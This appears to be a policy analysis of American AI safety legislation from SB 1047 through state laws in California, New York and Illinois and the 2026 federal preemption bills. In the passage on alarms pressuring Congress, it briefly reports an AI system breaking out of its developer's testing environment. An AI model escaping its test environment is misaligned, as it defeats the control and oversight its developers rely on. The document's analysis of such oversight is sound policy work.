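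Newsom's objection to the size threshold is also hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and takes no more account of where companies use their models. It differs in how much it requires of them. Industry pressure may have mattered as much as the reasons in the veto message, but the public record is not enough to tell. The Verge described Newsom as a governor with national ambitions who had to choose between California's technology industry and its entertainment industry, whose actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported the vetoed bill.

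### What survived in California and New York

The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto strengthened Wiener's position, because Newsom could not easily call SB 53 unscientific when it followed the advice of his own experts. Wiener won over the governor who had stopped him before, but he had to limit the bill to measures that the experts had recommended.

SB 53 became somewhat weaker as it moved through the legislature. The mid-2025 version protected contractors who reported dangers and let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither provision is in the final law. The law kept a requirement that developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to its text.

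New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors can sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, which gives governors great influence over the final text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul first offered to replace the bill with a nearly exact copy of SB 53. Legislators refused at first, then won back some provisions. She signed the original text on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from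 the technology industry.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same as SB 53 |
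| Safety framework | Written before training; must reflect reasonable care | Developer publishes and follows its own | Written and published before release | Developer publishes and follows its own |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outsider | None | Developer's own yearly review | None |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could recover damages | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
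| Limits on release | None allowed at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None allowed at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the change in who must comply, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the old and new penalties.

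Both enacted laws kept safety frameworks and incident reports, and neither makes developers pay damages. This fits what supporters and critics of the laws often say, that disclosure requirements survive opposition and liability does not. But the evidence about liability comes mostly from California, because New York's bill had no damages clause for Hochul to remove. The evidence in the table is stronger for limits on release and large fines. Both states dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, and New York cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent.

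The two cases are also not independent tests, because Hochul started from California's text. Her choice may show only that a governor under pressure likes to copy a law another governor has already signed.

New York's final law is stronger than California's in some ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may matter more than the deadline because officials can add detail later without going back to the legislature, so opponents will have to watch it for years.

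### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois enacted a requirement for outside audits when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. This counts against the idea that opponents will block anything stronger than disclosure requirements.

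But the audits are weaker than those in SB 1047. That bill's auditors would have checked a developer against every duty in the bill, including its duty of reasonable care. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. Since SB 315 also creates no private right to sue, it supports the view that liability is the hardest part to pass.

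In return, industry got a provision in SB 315 that bars cities and counties from regulating AI themselves (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm also argues that the three states' laws are now similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will sell the same models everywhere. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A company that had asked for one national rule could more easily accept a third law much like the first two than one with a new design.

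Illinois legislators could also add audits to an existing text. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modelled in large part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies had already accepted the frameworks and incident reports, so the fight was over the audits. This is some evidence that Wiener was right to settle for a weaker law in 2025, though the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 may also have helped the Illinois bill.

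### Why AI companies disagree about the rules

In 2024 most large developers opposed SB 1047. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, along with the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz was also a vocal opponent, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Elon Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company, xAI.

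AI companies' positions shifted as the bills became less demanding. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, both companies welcomed it while calling for a federal law. By 2026 both supported audits in Illinois, where trade groups still objected, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Trade groups represent many companies with different interests, so they often defend the position of their most reluctant members.

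A company may support a rule because it already does what the rule requires. Amodei told Newsom in 2024 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had adopted safety policies similar to those in SB 1047, while some competitors had adopted none and others had been vague. Nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. A binding rule would cost Anthropic little and force its less careful rivals to spend more.

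Competition can also make a rule attractive to a company that sincerely wants to be careful. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly:

- testing costs a developer $50 million
- skipping the tests exposes it to $100 million in expected losses from accidents
- a developer that tests while its rival skips loses $300 million in sales to the rival.

Each company loses $50 million if both test and $100 million if both skip testing. Yet each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, because it either takes $300 million from a rival that tests or avoids losing $300 million to one that doesn't. A rule that makes both test leaves both better off. Company executives often describe their industry this way, although it also gives them an excuse not to slow down alone.

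Some support is probably defensive. A developer that expects regulation anyway has reason to help write a mild version, and to prefer one national standard to fifty state ones. OpenAI's record fits this explanation well. It opposed the bill with damages and a ban on dangerous releases, then supported laws without either provision. A company can have several motives at once, and public statements cannot show how much each one matters.

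### Bootleggers, Baptists and the charge of capture

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a well-known account of such alliances in 1983. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the two groups did not need to cooperate.

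Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule that serves the public can take a form that serves particular companies. People who support a law on moral grounds care whether it passes but may pay less attention to details such as who is exempt, while companies with money at stake study those details closely.

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. He cast people who fear AI catastrophes as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would use safety rules to form a cartel protected from start-ups and free open-source models. The economic logic is sound. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million but only 0.05 percent at one that earns $10 billion.

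The fight over SB 1047 is poor evidence for this charge, because Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which they should have welcomed if it protected the largest companies. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz asked people who had called the bill a gift to OpenAI whether they would now withdraw the claim. He also challenged OpenAI to say whether it would support an identical federal law, since it had objected to a state making the rules. The bill's cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups from its direct duties, but opponents had a better argument about its indirect effects. Start-ups and researchers who build on free models would suffer if Meta stopped publishing them.

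Illinois fits Andreessen's theory better, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audits there. Still, their most likely competitors include Google and Meta, which can easily afford an audit. The theory would be more convincing if the law required expensive accreditation, or if the leading developers controlled who could work as an auditor.

Critics on the other side fear that companies will capture regulation by keeping it weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American rules. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine companies' control of information. The interviews show what informed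 observers believe, but 17 people are too few to establish how common any practice is, and the study did not measure whether industry influence changed particular laws.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) about technologies that companies present as protective. Some, such as synthetic data and encryption, can help a company place its data practices outside existing law. Companies can use others, including safety evaluations and methods for aligning models with human wishes, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The analysis is conceptual and legal, so it cannot show how often companies use the technologies for these purposes or whether regulators are persuaded.

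SB 53 illustrates their concern, because California built the law around policies that developers had already written for themselves. A defender could answer that the state had little else to work with, because nobody outside the companies knew how to write better standards. Both accounts may be true. The law made it harder for companies to abandon their promises but still let them decide what to promise.

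Companies can capture regulation by weakening the rules or by using them to shut out competitors, and the details of the bills help distinguish the two. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals would probably push for high fixed costs and low thresholds for coverage. In California and New York, the technology industry mostly pushed for lower costs, and the final laws applied their heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues. So far there is more evidence that companies have weakened these rules than that they have used them against competitors.

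### An alliance that agrees on what to stop

AI safety groups are small, so they rely on larger organisations with other concerns. Supporters of SB 1047 included the Service Employees International Union, SAG-AFTRA and the Latino Community Foundation, according to The Verge. Children's advocates and labour federations later backed SB 53. Nationally, religious and populist conservatives have joined critics of the AI industry, and this broad opposition contributed to the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws.

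Parents who want to keep a state's chatbot law, actors who want to keep a law about digital copies of their voices, and researchers who fear that humans will lose control of AI all have a reason to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. These groups distrust AI companies' voluntary promises and want governments to be free to act, even if they disagree about what governments should do.

General demands can also unite supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden; and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They did not have to agree on a definition that a court could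 apply, an agency to enforce the ban or a penalty for breaking it.

A binding rule requires those choices, and the allies' aims then diverge:

| Group | Main concern | Rules it tends to want |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Mass-casualty attacks and loss of control over AI | Tests, audits and incident reports for a few large developers |
| Child-safety groups | Harmful or manipulative chatbots | Age checks, limits on companion chatbots, and lawsuits by families |
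| Unions | Lost jobs, surveillance and automated management | Limits on employers and control over workers' likenesses |
| Religious conservatives | Human dignity, family life and sexual content | Restrictions on products that imitate intimate relationships |
| Populist conservatives | The power of large technology companies | Liability, and freedom for states to act |

Laws written for one concern often miss others. A small company can run a harmful companion chatbot on a model it rents from someone else. SB 53 does not apply to the company because it does not train a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the threshold to include it would also bring in thousands of ordinary businesses, which would revive the objections that helped defeat SB 1047.

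A politician can also satisfy some members of an alliance through separate bills. In September 2024, Newsom signed two bills to protect performers from unauthorised digital copies, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. SAG-AFTRA still wanted SB 1047, but it had already won the protections that mattered most to its members.

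In 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, an AI safety bill, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for children and another that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He signed a milder chatbot bill. The groups that had publicly supported the AI safety campaign did not do as well on their own priorities, which may make them less willing to help next time.

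Some disagreements are about principle. Civil-rights groups want rules against biased algorithms, and many conservatives regard such rules as political control over what AI systems say. Child-safety groups support age checks that privacy advocates oppose. Allies also differ on how much liability matters. AI safety groups accepted three state laws without it, but for families who believe a chatbot harmed their child, the right to sue may be the main point of a law.

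A few politicians bridge these divisions by proposing separate bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for evaluation. The next month they introduced another that would ban AI companions for minors. Separate bills let each group support what it cares about without adopting its allies' whole programme, but each bill has to get through Congress on its own.

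AI safety and child-safety groups in the same coalition can have conflicting interests when industry asks for limits on state law in return for federal regulation. An AI safety group might accept those limits to get a strong national rule on frontier models. A child-safety group could lose the state chatbot laws it campaigned for and get a federal law about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

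## How state laws lead to a fight over national rules

When one state regulates an industry over its objections, other states follow. Companies facing several sets of rules then start asking for a single national set, even if they had opposed any rule at all. Carmakers and food companies went through this sequence decades ago. Some AI companies now offer to accept federal safety duties in return for limits on state law, and they have a reason to do so only because states acted first.

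These companies want preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can set a national standard as a ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, or as a floor, which allows them. It can also impose a moratorium, which temporarily stops states from making or enforcing laws, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. Even if Congress does none of these, courts will set aside a state rule that directly conflicts with federal law.

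### Why companies take the issue to Congress

The legal scholar Roderick Hills argued in *Against Preemption* (2007) that state laws can help people who want national regulation by forcing the issue in Congress. Members of Congress dislike votes that anger either business or consumers, so they usually do nothing. That suits an unregulated industry, and the scattered supporters of a rule rarely have the money or access to make Congress act. State laws make congressional inaction expensive for companies. The companies then use their lobbyists to bring the issue to Congress, and because they are the ones asking for a change, they have to offer something to get the votes.

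Hills concluded that courts should leave state laws in force unless Congress has clearly overridden them. He argued that Congress would then have to debate the issue openly, which it might otherwise never do, though he did not claim that it would always choose strict rules.

To illustrate the bargain with invented numbers, suppose three states with 40 percent of a market adopt rules with a strength of 10. Complying with all three costs the industry $90 million a year, while a single federal rule would cost it $10 million for each point of strength. The industry would accept a federal ceiling with any strength below 9. For supporters, the state rules are like a national rule of strength 4, so they would accept anything above 4. Both sides gain from a deal between 4 and 9. If Congress suspended the state laws first, the industry would have no compliance costs and no reason to accept any rule.

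A deal is probably harder to reach for AI. Developers tend to sell the same model everywhere, so one state's safety law can protect people in every state. If supporters already have close to 10, they will accept a ceiling only in return for a federal rule stronger than the state ones. The three states' frontier laws are also so similar that complying with all of them may cost little more than complying with one. If the industry's total cost were $50 million instead of $90 million, the industry would refuse any federal rule above 5.

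### Cars, food labels and mortgages

California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s to reduce smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers first opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of preemption for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

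In 1965 Congress authorised the executive branch to write national emission rules, and the first ones, for 1968 models, largely followed California's. In 1967, after a long dispute, Congress overrode state emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones. Carmakers had found they could accept two standards but no more. Most of the country got a stronger rule than it had before, and California could keep tightening its own. Congress did not pass the much stricter Clean Air Act until 1970.

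Food manufacturers asked for preemption in the late 1980s, when many states were considering labelling bills. The administration of George H. W. Bush doubted that the country needed preemption, and state officials feared that federal rules would be weak and enforced from a distance. Congress won both over with the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required nutrition labels on most packaged food. States could enforce the federal rules but not change them, and they kept the power to require warnings about a food's safety.

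The fight over labeling genetically modified (GM) food ended with a federal rule weaker than Vermont's. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on GM products. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. In July 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels. It let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, instead of printing the words on the package.

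Food companies still got less than they wanted. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have barred state labels and made federal ones voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, and the version that passed four months later made disclosure mandatory. As Hills would predict, the industry had to accept a federal disclosure requirement to get rid of the state ones.

Banks avoided that bargain. Starting in 1999, North Carolina, Georgia and other states passed laws against predatory mortgage lending. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued a rule that exempted them from most of these laws. The OCC did forbid loans based mainly on the value of a borrower's home, without regard to ability to repay, but many state laws went much further, for example by limiting fees. State officials objected, but the OCC did not need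 their support or that of their allies in Congress.

The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani found in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017) that the OCC's rule raised annual lending by about 11 percent from 2004 to 2006 in the places it affected. House prices there rose faster and then fell harder. The rule was only a small part of the national crisis, because lenders that the OCC did not regulate made most subprime loans. Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law in 2010.

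The strength of these national rules seems to have depended more on the evidence behind the state rules. The number of states that might act doesn't explain the difference, since GM labels had spread to about as many legislatures as anything else on this list. Smog was a visible health problem, whereas experts broadly agreed that GM food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers, so few members of Congress had a reason to fight for a strict label.

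It also mattered who could override the states. Carmakers and food companies needed a majority in Congress to override state laws, so their opponents could demand something in return, whereas banks needed only a regulator that already agreed with them.

These cases are a biased test of Hills's theory because a federal authority acted in all of them. Several states can regulate an industry for years while Congress does nothing, as has happened so far with general data privacy.

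### Preemption without a federal rule

Colorado passed its broad AI law in 2024, and legislators in other states introduced hundreds of AI bills. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to press states into accepting the ban.

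Senators removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, but they were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it after failing to save it through a compromise with Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law on digital copies of musicians' voices.

The proposal was unusual because Congress has typically replaced the state laws it overrides with federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private companies or people in that field. A moratorium that imposed no federal duties on them might therefore have failed in court.

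In November 2025, Trump called for another attempt to preempt state AI laws, and House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Congress enacted the defence bill without preemption that month, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

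Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from certain broadband funds and asked officials to draft a law that would override state AI laws. The order placed no safety duty on developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

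On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's to the extent that they conflict with it. This resembles what the OCC did for banks, because the industry would not have to strike a bargain in Congress. But the OCC relied on banking statutes that had long limited what states could demand of national banks. No comparable federal statute covers AI, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

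In March the White House had gone back to Congress with a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". The trade association CCIA welcomed its urgency, and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that overly restrictive rules might bring legal challenges. The same month Blackburn released a draft that would limit state regulation of AI development but leave states some power to protect consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

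A smaller bipartisan bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require companies to disclose more about how they build the largest models. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reported that companies had asked for a federal transparency rule so they could follow one guideline instead of several state ones. OpenAI and Google had opposed California's safety bill two years earlier.

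### Federal duties in return for state power

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June 2026, shortly after Illinois's legislature passed its audit bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft would have made the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws national. Large developers would publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors. They would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough, which no state requires.

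The draft would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so states would have lost more than their frontier laws. California, for example, would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law that makes large AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft offered only voluntary federal standards to replace that part of the watermarking law. States could still have regulated how people use AI after its release, and victims could still have sued under product liability law.

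The draft would have softened the loss for states by ending the preemption after three years and letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, up from its current $15 million.

Some supporters of regulation objected to these terms. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

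The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would take less power from the states. It would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in just three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably remain in force.

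A judge might read the word "new" as sparing laws that states have already passed. But Rep. Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at the three existing frontier laws.

The federal duties also became stronger in some respects. The July bill added the power to suspend a dangerous model and set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency rules, far above California's maximum. But it limited the verification requirement to the very largest developers. It also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

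Some critics of the June draft changed their minds. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed something that could pass, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor a Senate draft that reporters described in September had become law by early December.

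Anthropic drafted its own version of the trade, a bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. In return, it would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a model blocked first and defend the order afterwards, which is much faster in an emergency but gives companies less protection from a mistaken or political decision.

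### The turn to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would now override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does. Lau and colleagues noted that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

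Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left her state room to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A full discussion draft followed within two weeks. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judged the draft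 the strongest of the three main federal bills but criticised its timing, because most duties would start only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately.

The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a federal licence before releasing an advanced model. It too would leave stronger state laws in force.

Like the Hawley-Blumenthal and Lieu bills, several other proposals dealt mainly with what the federal government should do, and less with the dispute over state law. The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to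 MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate. It does not define an AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

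### Floor, ceiling or a three-year freeze

Industry wants a ceiling partly so that developers can sell the same product everywhere, since training a frontier model costs a great deal and serving it to one more customer costs little. According to Keith, Schruers argued at a conference on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and leave companies unsure which rules apply. He said the goal was a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

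A democratic argument also supports a ceiling. If every developer follows California's rules nationwide, Californian legislators are making policy for people in Texas who cannot vote them out. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and can attract experts whom most states cannot.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends heavily on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, not only those on frontier safety.

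The argument that conflicting state laws justify national rules was weak when Fu and Phillips-Robins assessed it in September 2025. They found that most states regulated particular uses of AI and that only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers. California has since enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, but the two laws are similar, so the argument is still weak. Fu and Phillips-Robins had already suggested that federal law could sensibly begin with transparency rules for frontier developers.

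Opponents of a ceiling worry that the federal rule could be weak or that an administration could decline to enforce it. Letting state attorneys general enforce federal law, as Trahan's bills do, addresses the second worry but not the first, because states still could not add to a weak rule.

Companies might also regret a national ceiling, because a single federal regulator can delay a product nationwide. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation more than safety requires.

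A federal floor lets states keep their power to respond to new dangers. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. If the federal standard were strong enough, few states would have a reason to go beyond it, and companies would get most of the consistency they want.

But a floor gives companies no assurance of that. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law, plus any federal duties that no state had imposed. Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. That is easy when one law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident and another gives them 72. It is harder when a state law makes developers publish their full test results and a federal rule keeps some results secret so that attackers cannot use them.

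The three-year freeze in the June draft was a compromise. Trahan's office said the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged with the issue. If the federal duties remained after the freeze ended, companies would face both those duties and new state laws, which would give them a strong reason to bargain with Congress again.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The legislatures of all three states had passed their frontier laws in roughly the year before the draft came out. In their letter, the 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, also warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". A company could argue, for instance, that a state law on chatbots for children really regulates model development. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause and its exception for laws protecting minors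 reduce that danger.

### How far the AI record fits Hills's account

The offers to the states' defenders have grown since 2025:

| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money; the Justice Department could sue them | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws stricter than a light national standard | Few |
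| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers in three areas | Similar, with emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar, with audits of recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | No stronger laws | Government testing, safety standards and liability |

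Hills's account explains the first half of this record well. The industry's allies sought preemption from Congress because state laws threatened them. They lost when they offered nothing in return, and later proposals included duties that many developers had opposed in 2024. State officials and safety groups objected to the June draft, and a version with narrower preemption followed seven weeks later.

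Alarms about AI systems put pressure on Congress too, alongside the state laws. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between the White House framework in March and the much stronger draft in June. In July, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act justified the bill by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. These alarms probably made legislators want stronger duties than the state laws alone would have, but no one can cleanly separate the two effects.

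Hills's account also depends on industry having to go through Congress. The administration's lawsuits and the FTC's proposed statement are attempts to weaken state law without a vote, as the OCC did in 2004. If either succeeded, companies would have less reason to accept a federal safety law.

The November and December bills fit the theory less easily. A floor offers companies no relief from the state laws they dislike, so they have little reason to support it. Supporters of regulation are now asking Congress for a change, so by Hills's logic they will have to compromise. If Congress does nothing, the industry is left with state laws that are fairly mild and similar to one another. According to Broadband Breakfast, Schruers's association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. The floor makes the association's support less likely.

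Trahan and her allies could try to win without the industry's support. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin expects that supporters could get enough votes to override his veto only by weakening the bill until it was not especially useful. Supporters might instead attach popular measures, such as incident reporting, to legislation that Congress has to pass. House Republicans tried to attach preemption to the 2025 defence bill in the same way.

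A federal ceiling on state rules is still the most valuable thing supporters could offer the industry and its Republican allies. California, New York and Illinois would have to give up their own laws, so their representatives would want in return a federal rule that was clearly stronger and that a hostile administration could not refuse to enforce.

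## When parties and candidates compete to regulate

Supporters of an AI safety law can try to win votes in Congress with concessions, such as a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. They may need fewer concessions if voters care about the danger, because rivals for the same office may then compete to look tougher on it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the standard American example. Congress passed it almost unanimously, even though environmental groups still had little influence in Washington and the law imposed heavy costs on carmakers and factories.

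### Why votes can outweigh money

Olson explained why few people join a campaign for a benefit that everyone shares, but his reasoning applies less to how they vote. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote the reward from voting as R = pb − c + d, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, b is what a voter gains if their preferred candidate wins, c is the cost of voting, and d is the satisfaction of taking part.

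Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to a citizen who has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Then pb, the expected benefit of voting for the rule, is a ten-thousandth of a cent, far too little to justify a trip to the polls. But for people who are voting anyway, choosing the candidate who supports the rule takes no extra effort, so even a tiny benefit can settle their choice.

The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, used this reasoning to answer critics who thought the environmental laws of the early 1970s had disproved Olson. He drew on a 1986 model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which legislators want votes, interest groups can offer only campaign money, and citizens can offer only votes. If citizens know what they want and how a proposal would affect it, interest groups cannot change policy at all. Money therefore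 matters most on issues that voters ignore or do not understand.

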